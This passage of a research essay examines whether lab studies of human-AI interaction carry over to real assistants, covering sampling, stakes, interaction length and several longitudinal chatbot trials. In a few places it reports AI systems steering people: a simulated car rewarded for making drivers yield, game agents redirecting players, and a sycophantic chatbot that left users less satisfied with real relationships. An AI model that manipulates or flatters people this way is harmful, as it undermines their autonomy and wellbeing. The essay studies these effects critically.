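A group's weight is its share of users divided by its share of the sample, so weighting a group with nobody in the sample would mean dividing by zero. Weighting can't correct for that group's absence because the study contains no information about how its members would react, and multiplying other people's reactions can't supply it.

People in crisis are the most important group that such samples are likely to miss. Someone who has just lost a job or is thinking about suicide is unlikely to sign up to play a cooking game for $11, and some who tried would fail the comprehension quiz and be excluded. Small samples can miss uncommon groups even without such barriers. If a group makes up 5 per cent of a population, a random sample of 25 people will include none of its members 28 per cent of the time.

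Suppose 5 per cent of an assistant's users are in crisis, and the average effect on the other 95 per cent is the 3.6 points calculated above. Then the average across all users is:

*0.95 × 3.6 + 0.05 × effect on people in crisis*

If the effect on people in crisis is zero, the average effect is 3.4 points. If it is 40 points, eleven times the effect on everyone else, the average rises to only 5.4. A study of teamwork may need only the average, and leaving out people in crisis changes that estimate modestly. But a study that leaves them out cannot support a claim that a system is safe for vulnerable people, because it would not detect the 40-point effect.

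Recruiting people who have been in crisis before would help only partly. People go in and out of crisis, and a volunteer who feels well enough to take part may respond to advice very differently when in crisis again.

Games often lack professionals as well, but evidence from economics gives little reason to think they would be harder to sway. *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments* (Kessler and Vesterlund, 2015) cites a review by Guillaume Fréchette of 13 studies that compared professionals with students in standard laboratory games. The professionals came closer than the students to what economic theory predicts in only one of those studies.

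Professionals can also behave differently for reasons unrelated to their expertise. In one experiment, chief executives and students in Costa Rica played a trust game, where one player passes money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second player decides how much to give back. The executives passed more and returned more. Al-Ubaydli and List recount possible explanations: executives may be more trusting in daily life, they may care more about how they look to a researcher, or the sums, which were the same for both groups, may have been too small to matter to them.

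### Money, norms and being watched

Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*, put these possibilities into a simple model. Steven Levitt and John List, both economists at the University of Chicago, were writing about games that measure generosity and fairness. They assume that people choose the action that gives them the most satisfaction, which has two parts:

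*satisfaction = moral gain or cost (action, stakes, norms, scrutiny) + wealth (action, stakes)*

Larger stakes make a selfish act more profitable, but they usually also mean more harm to someone else, which increases people's moral reluctance to do it. Levitt and List point out that people forgive shoplifting more readily than the embezzlement of millions. Social and legal norms against an act also increase this reluctance, as does closer scrutiny by others.

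To see how the parts interact, suppose a player in a shared-score game can earn a private bonus by abandoning their partner. The moral cost, in dollars, is 30 cents for every dollar of bonus, because the partner loses out, plus $2 for breaking the norm of teamwork and $1.50 because a researcher is recording the game. (The figures are invented.)

| Bonus | Researcher recording? | Moral cost | What the player does |
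|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | Yes | $4.70 | Stays with the partner |
| $4 | No | $3.20 | Takes the bonus |
| $10 | Yes | $6.50 | Takes the bonus |

An experimenter who ran only the first version would conclude that this player is loyal. Raising the stakes or switching off the recording reverses the result. But if the player weighed the harm to the partner at a full dollar for every dollar of bonus, no bonus would be large enough to tempt them.

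Levitt and List generally expect money to matter more as stakes rise, though they allow that it may not. They mention two models that give different answers. In Matthew Rabin's model, concern for fairness disappears once stakes are high enough, while in John Ledyard's, the size of the stakes doesn't affect how much people contribute to a shared fund. Researchers therefore can't predict from theory alone how a result will change as the sums get larger.

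The cooking game is an extreme case because players in the two Prolific studies above received a set fee. An extra soup earned them no money, so the wealth part of the model is the same whatever a player does. The only exception was in Sarkar and colleagues' study, which warned players that they could lose the fee if they hardly scored at all. People were presumably playing for the points themselves, or because they wanted to do what the study asked.

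Levitt and List quote the psychologist Martin Orne, who wrote in 1962 that participants will accept almost any request once told it is part of an experiment. A player who steps aside for an agent that blocks the onions may be yielding to the agent or may think the job is to cooperate with it. At home, with nobody checking for cooperation, the same person might push back or close the program. Games may therefore overstate how readily people go along with an AI system. There is less reason to suspect this when the choice has no moral side, because only money then matters in Levitt and List's model, and many people may feel that ignoring a program wrongs nobody.

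### The dispute with Camerer

The field evidence behind this argument includes List's study of sports card dealers. Buyers offered a price, and the dealer chose the quality of the card to give them. Better cards cost the dealers more, so giving a good card for a generous offer looks like returning a kindness. When dealers knew they were in an experiment, they supplied better cards than they did for the same prices in the ordinary market. In the market, dealers were more generous when they had a reputation to protect, and in some conditions without that pressure List found no generosity. He concluded that the dealers' kindness in the laboratory had more to do with being observed than with a preference for fairness.

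Colin Camerer, an economist who runs laboratory experiments, wrote a reply to Levitt and List. As Kessler and Vesterlund summarise it, he argued that the differences between laboratory and field matter less than Levitt and List suggest, and that experimenters can remove most of them. They can raise stakes that are too low, for example, or recruit traders when students are the wrong subjects. The exception is that participants know they are being observed, because ethics rules generally require telling people they are in a study. Camerer saw no evidence that experiments built to resemble a particular setting fail to predict behaviour there.

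He also separated two purposes of experiments. On what he called the policy view, an experiment should forecast what will happen in some target setting, so it matters very much whether its results hold there. On the science view, which is close to Mook's, an experiment tests a general principle, and asking whether it matches a particular setting is a distraction.

Camerer also reanalysed the card dealers' data. He focused on the part where he thought laboratory and market conditions matched most closely, and found that some of the differences became only marginally significant. Al-Ubaydli and List objected that he had discarded much of the data and chosen unusual statistical tests. They tried to repeat his three tests and got different results for two, though they concede that this hardly affects his argument.

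Al-Ubaydli and List's larger objection is that researchers can change the stakes and the task in a laboratory, but the participants are still people who agreed to take part. Camerer suggested modeling statistically who volunteers, paying higher fees for turning up, and recruiting from groups in which nearly everyone agrees to take part. Al-Ubaydli and List doubt that these remedies would work in many of the settings economists study. They prefer natural field experiments, in which people go about their business without knowing that a researcher has randomly varied something. Their main evidence that who volunteers can make a considerable difference is Slonim and colleagues' study of students. However, they report that it has not done so in their own field experiments with people who knew they were taking part.

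The two sides disagree less than the tone of the exchange suggests. Kessler and Vesterlund observe that nearly all the argument is about the size of effects, and that perhaps nobody involved disputes that their direction usually carries over. They explain that direction carries over more easily because it requires only that more of the cause never reverses its effect and that nothing in the new setting reverses it either, while size carries over only if the cause adds the same amount to the outcome at every level, whatever else is going on. Their example is the winner's curse, the tendency of the highest bidder in an auction to have overestimated the item's value. Telling bidders more about the item should reduce the problem for students and oil executives alike, though probably not by the same amount.

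List has since defended lab experiments more directly, arguing in *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments* (2026) that without experiments economists would have only observational data, which makes it hard to tell what caused what.

By Camerer's distinction, paying participants a flat fee of $11 is a minor weakness when the game tests whether a silent program can redirect a person at all. But the flat fee seriously weakens any forecast, based on the game, of how often people will let an assistant redirect their savings, whether or not the game's designers intended that use.

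### When the stakes are only a label

Some researchers try to give participants a stake in the outcome by offering a bonus. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed how 97 studies paid crowdworkers to make decisions with AI help. Their review excludes games and ends in 2023, but it gives a good picture of normal practice. Fifty-two of the papers mentioned a bonus, and researchers often described bonuses as a way to make the experiment more like real life. Only 12 papers discussed how the payments might have affected their results, and eight did not mention payment.

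The payments were small. One study added 5 cents for a correct prediction and took away 2 cents for a wrong one. Another paid $1 for taking part and $5 more to anyone who got over 65 per cent of the answers right. The second bonus is larger, but the stake in a single choice depends on how much that choice changes the payment. Participants who are sure to pass 65 per cent, or who have already missed too many answers to reach it, have no financial incentive to get the next one right.

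Collins and colleagues described the stakes in words instead of using money. In their first study, participants learned how accurate the human and the AI worker would be on each project, and how much more or less the human would enjoy it than their usual work, but not how important the project was. A 10-point difference in accuracy counted about as much as a 35-point difference in enjoyment, on a scale from −100 to 100. Participants were therefore willing to assign a project to a less accurate human who would enjoy it enough.

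The second study labelled each project as low, medium or high stakes. Suppose the AI is 10 points more accurate. The results imply that participants would still lean towards the human worker once the task offered this much extra enjoyment:

| Label | Enjoyment needed to offset 10 points of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Low stakes | 30 points |
| Medium stakes | 40 points |
| High stakes | 61 points |

The pattern is clear, and with 600 people the uncertainty around each figure is small. But participants earned $12 an hour whatever they chose. The projects were hypothetical, so no worker was actually bored, and participants lost nothing by assigning a high-stakes task to the worse worker. In Levitt and List's terms, the label changed the norm for how a responsible manager ought to behave and left the wealth part of the model unchanged. Each participant also saw 21 projects with each label, so the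 change was hard to miss, and some may have guessed that they were supposed to react to it.

A label therefore describes a stake, and the result shows how people think importance should affect a decision. It may well predict which way real managers lean, but it is much weaker evidence of what a manager will do when the accurate choice makes a colleague miserable and the kind one loses a client. A modest step towards real stakes would be to have another participant actually do the assigned task, and to pay the "manager" according to how well it turns out.

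Language models reacted to the labels much more strongly than people did. Collins and colleagues gave the same decisions to 21 models and measured how many more points of enjoyment it took to offset one point of accuracy when stakes went from low to high. The increase was about 3 points for people and a median of 18 for the models. For five models, enjoyment never outweighed accuracy on a high-stakes project. AI agents posing as participants would therefore have exaggerated the effect being studied, which makes the study's strict screening easier to justify.

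### Why higher stakes can raise or lower reliance on AI

Someone who cares more about an outcome will often check the AI's answer more carefully. Checking is worth the trouble when:

*chance that the AI is wrong × cost of a mistake > cost of checking*

Suppose the AI is wrong 10 per cent of the time, a check always catches the error, and the user would pay 50 cents to avoid the effort of checking. In the study that added 5 cents for a right answer and deducted 2 for a wrong one, a mistake costs 7 cents. Checking saves 0.7 cents on average, so a sensible participant won't check. If a mistake costs $100, checking saves $10 on average. On these figures, people should start to check when a mistake costs more than $5, and follow fewer wrong answers as a result.

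That calculation assumes that the user can check the AI's answer. Suppose instead that they can't, because the question is about drug interactions they don't understand. Alone they would be right 60 per cent of the time, and the AI is right 80 per cent of the time. Following it raises the chance of a good outcome by 20 points, which is worth 20 cents if $1 depends on the answer and $20 if $100 does. A person who values making up their own mind at $1 will ignore the AI in the first case and follow it in the second. In this situation, it is reasonable for people to rely on the AI more when the stakes are higher. The same reasoning misleads people if they believe the AI is right 80 per cent of the time when it is right only half the time.

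Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. They report that people are less likely to accept bad advice when a right answer is worth much more to them, as when they are trying to avoid sending their boss an unprofessional email rather than guessing the mood of a tweet. They also report that people without expertise rely more on AI, especially as the task becomes more complex. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, and about half listed lay participants, or tasks far from the participants' expertise, as a limitation.

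Kaur and colleagues found that studies that varied the payment directly got different results. In one, rewards affected over-reliance, meaning how often people accepted wrong advice. In another, the amount at stake made no difference to how much people said they trusted a model, over the limited range of sums tested. These results are compatible, since a person can trust a system as much as before and still check it more often when money depends on the answer.

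Levitt and List note that participants in a laboratory cannot ask a friend or an expert what to do. Outside a study, someone deciding whether to have an operation can ask an assistant, then a doctor, then a sister who had the same operation. High stakes might lead that person to consult the assistant more often but give its answer less weight in the final decision. A study that only lets participants follow or ignore the AI will record at most one of those changes.

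## How long the interaction lasted

People may respond to an AI system differently the twentieth time they use it than the first. By then they know how it tends to behave, and they may have come to trust it, grown tired of it or learned to work around it. A cooking game leaves little time for any of this, whereas a person might use an assistant every day for a year.

### Episode, session and training horizon

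The interaction length reported in a paper may be the length of one round, of the participant's whole visit, or of the period over which the AI was trained to earn reward.

An episode is one round of a game, from a fresh kitchen to a final score. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, an episode with each AI partner lasted 200 steps. How long that takes depends on how fast the researchers run the game. At five steps a second it would take 40 seconds, but the 400-step games in the 2026 study of steering partners ran much more slowly and took three to six minutes.

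A session is everything a participant does in one sitting, including the instructions and the questionnaires. Its length usually overstates how much contact a person had with any one AI. In the 200-step study, for example, the median session lasted 34 minutes and covered six partners. Calendar time can also overstate contact. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes an earlier study that lasted three weeks but consisted of seven five-minute conversations, or 35 minutes in all.

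The training horizon is the stretch of time over which training counts the AI's reward. Sarkar and colleagues call it *T* and define the total that an agent learns to maximise as:

*return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᵀ⁻¹rᵀ₋₁*

Here *r* is the reward at each step, and γ is the discount factor for later rewards, which was 0.99 in Hong and colleagues' formula. Rewards after the last step don't count. At 0.99, a point earned 100 steps from now is worth 37 per cent of a point earned immediately, and one earned after 400 steps is worth about 2 per cent, so an agent can be short-sighted even within a single game.

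The horizon determines whether training rewards an AI for changing what someone does later. Suppose that teaching a partner a new habit loses the agent 20 points in the current game but gains it 5 extra points in every later game. An agent that trains on single games will learn not to teach the habit. If it trains on runs of ten games with the same partner, teaching the habit in the first game loses 20 points and gains 45 over the other nine, so training favours teaching it.

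An AI can still have lasting effects on people without a long training horizon. A partner trained on single games may leave a player with a habit that lasts for weeks, a side effect that training neither rewarded nor penalised. Many assistants may be in a similar position. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* that developers typically train AI models on the preferences people express in single interactions, although people use the models for much longer.

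### Twenty rounds with the same partner

People can change how they play in as little as 15 minutes. In a demonstration experiment for *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk each played 20 rounds with one partner in the Cramped Room kitchen. The partner was either another person or an AI that had trained with copies of itself and did not learn during the experiment. The experiment took about 15 minutes, so rounds lasted less than 45 seconds on average. After the researchers excluded inactive players, 23 people with an AI partner and 18 human pairs remained.

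The human pairs improved steadily. The human-AI pairs' scores did not change significantly, but the humans in those pairs made a growing share of the deliveries.

A single-round study would have measured people when they contributed least to deliveries, and it would have compared the AI teams with human pairs who had not yet worked out how to cooperate. Even over all 20 rounds, researchers who recorded only the score would have concluded that nothing happened in the AI teams.

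The AI's behaviour stayed fixed, so the change must have started with the people. The AI may not have influenced them, though, because practice alone could have the same effect. Researchers could check this by giving some players an AI that prefers delivering and others an AI that prefers carrying onions. If people's deliveries rose by the same amount with both, practice would be the more likely explanation.

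Players with an AI partner also waited in a simulated waiting room for 5 to 25 seconds, as if the website were finding them another person. Those who believed it may have adapted to a teammate they thought was human. The comparison with human pairs is even weaker, because the researchers recruited the two groups separately instead of assigning people at random.

The number of rounds is a poor guide to how much time people had to learn. In the same paper, other participants played 30 rounds of a volleyball game, each lasting a single point, and improved little or not at all with either kind of partner. The game requires precise timing, so 30 points was probably too little practice.

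### Drivers who stopped giving way

Players in the cooking game had no reason to resist their partner, but robotics researchers had already studied interactions where people did. In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022), people shared a simulated road with an autonomous car that was rewarded for slowing them down without a collision. They scored points for getting further along the road. Each person met the car 36 times, 12 each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout.

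Ten people drove with a steering wheel and pedals. Another 45 took part online, where they watched the start of each meeting and chose from a menu whether to yield or pass. The car slowed people down at first. By the last meeting, the online participants were passing it more often and the drivers were getting further along the road. The drivers had practised without the car until they reached expert scores, which makes it less likely that they were just getting better at driving. Their gain was significant in all three settings, but the online change was not significant at the roundabout, where people had rarely yielded from the start.

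A study of only the first few meetings would have correctly shown that the car could make people yield, but that finding would have been wrong as a forecast of the thirtieth meeting.

A later paper, *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025), traces the failure to the car's model of the driver. The car planned each meeting as a separate game with a driver who always reacts in the same way, while the real driver was learning across all 36 meetings. The paper defines the full horizon of an interaction as the number of meetings multiplied by the length of each. It proposes a robot that keeps updating its estimate of how the person is adapting.

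People can adapt only to what they can predict. In the 2022 paper, 11 people each crossed a room while a drone flew across their path, 25 times with each of two control programs. One program made the drone back off whenever the person came within a fixed distance. The other switched at random between a shorter and a longer distance, and its drone spent significantly less time backing off. People seemed to push past the predictable drone more as they got to know it, but the increase between the first eight crossings and the last eight could have been due to chance.

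The drivers also had unusually good feedback, because they lost ground within seconds every time they yielded. Someone whose assistant steers them towards a worse insurance policy may not find out for years, if ever. Learned resistance is therefore more plausible for influence with a quick and visible drawback, such as an annoying interruption, than for bad advice whose harm appears later.

### How small effects add up

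Resistance is one of several ways repetition can weaken influence. Another is habituation, where something loses its effect as it becomes familiar. A changed belief can also fade between meetings. But repetition can also strengthen influence. People may come to trust a system that has been right before, or become dependent on it. Someone who hands over a task for long enough may also lose the skill to do it, and with it the ability to notice a bad suggestion.

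A simple model shows how much these processes matter. Suppose a person and an AI disagree about something, and each session closes 5 per cent of whatever gap remains. Then:

*share of the gap closed after n sessions = 1 − 0.95ⁿ*

After 20 sessions, the person has moved 64 per cent of the way to the AI's view. If the person's responsiveness instead falls by a fifth each time, so that sessions close 5 per cent of the remaining gap, then 4 per cent, then 3.2 per cent, and so on, the person has moved only 22 per cent of the way after 20 sessions. The table adds two more invented cases, one in which trust grows and one in which the AI's influence fades between sessions.

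| What happens over time | After 1 session | After 5 sessions | After 20 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness grows by a twentieth each session | 5% | 25% | 82% |
| Responsiveness stays the same | 5% | 23% | 64% |
| Responsiveness stays the same, but a tenth of the total shift fades before the next session | 5% | 19% | 33% |
| Responsiveness falls by a fifth each session | 5% | 16% | 22% |

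The first session has the same effect in every case, so a larger sample would measure the 5 per cent more precisely without showing which row applies. A second session would hardly help, because it moves the person a further 4.75 percentage points if responsiveness is constant and 3.8 if it is falling, and few studies could detect a difference that small. By the twentieth session, the highest figure is nearly four times the lowest.

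In the row for falling responsiveness, the total shift never goes much above 22 per cent, however many sessions follow. In the row for fading, the shift levels off at about 34 per cent, then halves within seven days once daily sessions stop. To detect that drop, researchers would need to measure people's views some time after the last session.

In the model, the AI pushes the same way every time and nobody else pushes back. A real assistant may be inconsistent, and a user's friends may disagree with it, so the percentages are not forecasts.

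### When the appeal wears off

Several research teams have followed people who talked to chatbots for days or weeks. These trials are the best available check on the predictions of one-session studies. However, none of those described here tested people's skills without the AI before and after the trial, so they provide no evidence about loss of skill.

People tend to like a friendly AI in a single session. Kirk and colleagues tested whether that lasts, in a trial with 2,028 UK adults who talked to an AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1, to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very friendly, and assigned people to them at random. After the first conversation, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference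 had fallen to 4 points, as people grew a little tired of the friendly versions and came to like the cold ones more. Measuring only the first session would have given the right direction but overstated the later difference by a factor of nearly three.

Attachment followed a different pattern. The sadness people reported when conversations ended rose by an average of about 2 points a week, and faster with the friendlier versions. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access, so the end of the study may have caused some of what looks like slow accumulation.

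The researchers also ran a parallel study in which 1,506 people had one conversation and answered the same questions a month later. After a month of daily use, people who had talked to the friendlier versions were 5.8 points more interested in future AI companionship. After one conversation the difference was 1.3 points, which could easily be chance. The effect may need repetition, or one conversation may have had an effect that faded during the month. A survey on the same day would have been needed to find out. People were also randomly assigned to a version within each study, but not to the long or short study.

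The friendlier versions improved people's mood immediately after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the month. They made no detectable difference to emotional or social health at the end, so the immediate improvement was a poor guide to lasting benefit.

### Heavy use and dependence

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports another four-week trial, run jointly by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). People averaged 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the four weeks.

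The finding that attracts most attention is that people who used the chatbot more each day ended the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers accounted for how lonely and dependent they were at the start. Although the trial's title mentions random assignment, this result is a correlation, because people chose how long to talk, with averages ranging from 1 to 28 minutes a day. Someone whose month was going badly might have talked more because they were lonely.

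Earlier studies had reported that chatbots can reduce loneliness in the short term. In this trial, loneliness fell slightly, but people also spent less time socialising. Everyone had a chatbot, so there was no comparison group, and holidays or the season could explain both changes. The trial therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the earlier results.

Random assignment does allow a comparison between text and voice. After the researchers adjusted for time spent, people in the voice groups reported less dependence than those using text. That adjustment is a weakness because the voices led people to talk for longer, with 6.2 minutes a day for the expressive voice and 4.4 for text. If longer conversations cause dependence, adjusting for time removes part of the voices' effect. The researchers also first measured dependence after a week of use, so the baseline includes any effect from that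 week.

### Advice, days and weeks later

A study can also observe people for a long time after a short exposure. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by a team mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In it, 2,302 people talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o once, for 20 minutes. Most discussed a question about their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95 per cent of the participants answered further questions.

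Of those who had discussed a personal question, 75.6 per cent said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of the hobby group. The difference is hard to interpret because confronting a manager is a very different action from trying a new recipe. The high rate supports a prediction from short studies that one conversation can affect what people do afterwards. People's stated intentions at the end of the conversation also predicted whether they later said they had acted, which is reassuring for experiments that measure only intentions. However, both measures are self-reports, and people who remember saying they would follow the advice may feel obliged to say they did.

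The lesson from the wellbeing results was the opposite. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies. By the follow-up, the difference was no longer detectable. A study that ended with the conversation would have reported that seeking advice from AI lowered wellbeing and missed that the effect was temporary. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether either kind of conversation was better than none.

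How large a design choice's effect appears can also depend on how many times people have received advice. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, had 992 people talk to an AI about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the AI used the person's answers to an earlier survey about themselves, another used summaries of their previous conversations, and a third had no personal information. After the first day, people with either personalised version were less willing to take its advice than people with the plain one, by about 0.4 standard deviations. Willingness then rose in all three groups, and faster in the survey group, whose gap with the plain group roughly halved by the fifth day in the fitted trend.

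The researchers suggest that people may find it intrusive when an AI seems to know them before they know it. That can't fully explain the result, because the version with conversation summaries had nothing to remember on the first day. But it had the same instructions to personalise its replies, which may have put people off. People who used this version also showed no significant sign of catching up.

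A one-day version of the experiment would have suggested that personalisation makes people less receptive to advice. Luettgau and colleagues found a small difference in the other direction. When GPT-4o had people's personal details, 77.7 per cent reported following its advice, compared with 73.6 per cent when it didn't. The two studies don't strictly conflict, because one measured willingness on the day and the other measured reported action weeks later. But anyone using first-day willingness to forecast later behaviour would have predicted a difference in the wrong direction.

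People in all three groups of the five-day study also felt closer to the AI each day, and personalisation made no detectable difference to this. The analysis excludes the roughly one in ten people who dropped out. If those people disliked the conversations, closeness would have grown less among everyone who started than the analysis shows.

### Feeling understood

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of one conversation with several weeks of interaction. A sycophantic AI readily affirms what the user thinks. In one experiment, 592 people discussed a personal situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral AI. Afterwards, those who had talked to the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them.

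A separate trial assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to none. Those with an AI talked to it every other day for three weeks. By the end, people with the sycophantic AI were less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they spent no less time with others. The short experiment had therefore correctly indicated the direction of this small difference, but it measured an expectation about one conversation and could not have predicted the difference's size.

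People with the sycophantic AI were more inclined than the neutral group to turn to it for advice, relative to friends and family. This difference appeared early in the three weeks and persisted. Both groups increasingly felt that the AI understood them, although the researchers cleared the chat history after every conversation. Ratings of mood and certainty stayed level or fell slightly.

Kirk and colleagues found the reverse in their four-week trial, where perceived understanding fell by 1.7 points a week on a 100-point scale. Their measure also covered whether people felt connected to the AI and thought it was aware of their feelings, some of their participants talked about politics instead of personal matters, and they varied the AI's friendliness rather than how readily it agreed. Any of these could explain the difference. Because the two trials were of similar length but had opposite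 results, it is risky to extend a trend from either one to a different assistant.

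## What happens when one feature of a game is changed

The trials of friendly and sycophantic AIs differed in several ways, so we can't tell which difference reversed the trend in how well people felt understood. In a laboratory, researchers can keep the task the same, change one feature and see whether the result changes. They can also test every combination of two or more features to learn whether one alters the effect of another. This matters when applying results from a game to an AI assistant, because the two differ in many features.

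### Two toy cars on one road

Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025), in *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, used the chicken game, in which two drivers head towards each other on a single-lane road. Each wants to reach the far end quickly, and leaving the road cuts a car's speed by 75 per cent. If *b* is the value of driving straight through and *c* is the cost of swerving, your payoffs are:

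| | The other driver goes straight | The other driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
| You go straight | 0 (a crash) | *b* |
| You swerve | *b* − *c* | *b* − *c* |

Suppose *b* is 10 and *c* is 4. If you expect the other driver to swerve, going straight gets you 10 instead of 6. If you expect them to go straight, swerving gets you 6 instead of 0. Two drivers who meet repeatedly can do better by taking turns going straight, so that each gets 10 in one round and 6 in the next, an average of 8. But one of them has to swerve first, with no guarantee that the other will swerve next time.

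The researchers recruited 240 crowdworkers in the United States and put them in 120 pairs. Each pair played ten rounds. In every round a driver's bonus started at $1.50 and shrank as time passed, and a driver who crashed or took more than 30 seconds got no bonus for that round. The experiment had three features with two versions each:

- the cars were either palm-sized robots on a model landscape or virtual copies of them;
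- drivers either steered for themselves or had autosteering, which swerved the car just before a head-on collision;
- drivers either could not communicate or had two buttons that sent "Go ahead." and "Thank you!".

The study used a 2×2×2 design, with 15 pairs in each of the eight combinations. Everyone drove remotely from home, watching through a camera view in a web browser. The researchers matched the views and controls closely, so the main difference between the physical and virtual settings was that people in the physical setting knew the cars were real.

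The AI in this game is a driving aid, not a partner, so the experiment measures how an AI changes the way two people treat each other. The cooking game cannot show this kind of influence because it involves only one person and one AI.

### The effect of realism depended on messages

Without autosteering, the percentages of rounds with turn-taking and with collisions were:

| Outcome | Messages? | Virtual cars | Physical cars | Change |
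|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-taking | No | 15.3% | 4.7% | −10.6 points |
| Turn-taking | Yes | 17.3% | 24.7% | +7.4 points |
| Collisions | No | 18.7% | 11.3% | −7.4 points |
| Collisions | Yes | 22.7% | 10.7% | −12.0 points |

Physical cars made turn-taking rarer when drivers could not communicate and more common when they could. The size of the interaction is the difference between the two changes:

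*7.4 − (−10.6) = 18 points*

Averaged over the message conditions, making the cars physical reduced turn-taking by only 1.6 percentage points, so an experimenter who looked at that average might have concluded that realism made no difference. Changing one feature at a time would also have been misleading. With virtual cars and no messages, turn-taking occurred in 15.3 per cent of rounds. Making the cars physical lowered that figure by 10.6 points, while adding messages raised it by 2. Adding these two effects together predicts 6.7 per cent for physical cars with messages, but the actual figure was 24.7 per cent.

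A single correction factor fails for the same reason. To convert a virtual result into a physical one, you would multiply turn-taking by 0.31 if drivers had no messages and by 1.43 if they did. With autosteering, no pair took turns in any of the four conditions, so no factor fitted to those pairs could be used to predict turn-taking in manual driving. The factors for collisions are closer together, at 0.60 and 0.47, but with autosteering collisions became so rare that it made no meaningful difference whether the setting was virtual or physical. So a correction also has to be specific to the outcome, even within one game.

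Shirado and colleagues offer an explanation for the reversal. Taking turns requires one driver to give way and the other to return the favour in a later round. People driving physical cars swerved later, which left the other driver less time to notice the concession and use it. Messages helped drivers return the favour, and people communicated more after a concession if the cars were physical. A statistical analysis of these steps fits the explanation. But the researchers did not randomly assign who swerved late or who sent a message, so the explanation is less certain than the effects of the features they did assign.

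### How firm is the 18-point difference?

Each condition has 150 rounds, so 4.7 per cent is 7 rounds and 24.7 per cent is 37. A pair that alternates from start to finish adds ten rounds to the count, so four such pairs could account for all 37.

The reported p-value for the interaction is 0.017, from a regression on 1,200 rounds that appears to treat every round as a separate observation. But rounds by the same pair are bound to be related, since turn-taking is by definition a pattern across rounds. If the correlation between a pair's rounds is 0.2, the correction used earlier for repeated cooking games divides the test statistic by about 1.7 and raises the p-value to roughly 0.15. Any correlation above about 0.05 would raise the p-value above the usual cut-off. The reversal is plausible, but the experiment is too small to measure it well.

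Interactions are hard to measure. In a design like this, an interaction is a difference between two differences, and its margin of error is twice that of a feature's average effect, so measuring it as precisely takes four times as many pairs. A paper that reports no significant interaction may have had too few participants to find one.

Timing may also have affected the comparison between physical and virtual cars. The researchers registered their plans for the two settings separately, in 2022 and 2023, and the turn-taking rates for physical cars with manual steering are almost identical to those in an experiment they had already published. If the physical sessions came earlier, some of the apparent effect of realism could be due to a change in the pool of workers on the recruitment site. That would not affect comparisons within one setting, such as the 20-point gain from messages with physical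 cars.

### Why turn-taking disappeared

With autosteering, when both drivers go straight, the cars swerve at the last moment and each driver loses a little time instead of crashing. Suppose this lowers each driver's payoff by 1, compared with 4 for swerving by hand. Going straight then earns 9 if the other driver also goes straight and 10 if they swerve, while swerving earns 6 either way, so going straight is always better. Taking turns still earns each driver an average of 8, but that is now less than the 9 each gets if they ignore each other and both go straight.

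The real payoffs seem to have been like this. *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023), which reports the earlier experiment, found that people with autosteering earned more than even those who successfully took turns by hand, so giving up turn-taking was a sensible response to a different game. In the 2025 experiment, the share of driving that the researchers classed as purely self-interested rose from 19.4 to 66.6 per cent with autosteering. That figure describes what people did when courtesy no longer raised their earnings, and it doesn't show that the technology made them care less about others.

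The 2023 experiment also changed the kind of automation. Its 150 pairs of participants used only physical cars. One version had autobraking, which stopped the car once in front of an obstacle and then left the decision to the driver. Without messages, autobraking raised the share of rounds in which only one driver gave way from 34.6 to 48.6 per cent, whereas autosteering cut it to 4.7 per cent. With messages, pairs with autobraking took turns in 32 per cent of rounds, compared with 24.7 per cent for manual driving, though the evidence that autobraking affected turn-taking was weak. Whether driver assistance made people less considerate therefore depended on which device the researchers had installed.

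Payoffs may be only part of the explanation. In another version, cars had both devices, and the automatic stop and slow swerve took more time than swerving by hand. Drivers could again earn most by taking turns, but they took turns in only 5.3 per cent of rounds, with or without messages. They also sent messages less than half as often as manual drivers. Shirado and colleagues suggest that once a crash is impossible, people stop seeing the road as a problem they have to solve together.

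In a further test, 15 pairs drove with autosteering for five rounds, then without it for five more. Giving way did not measurably recover after autosteering was turned off. Autosteering may have had a lasting effect, but five rounds may also have been too few for a pair to build a habit of taking turns.

### Toy cars and small bonuses

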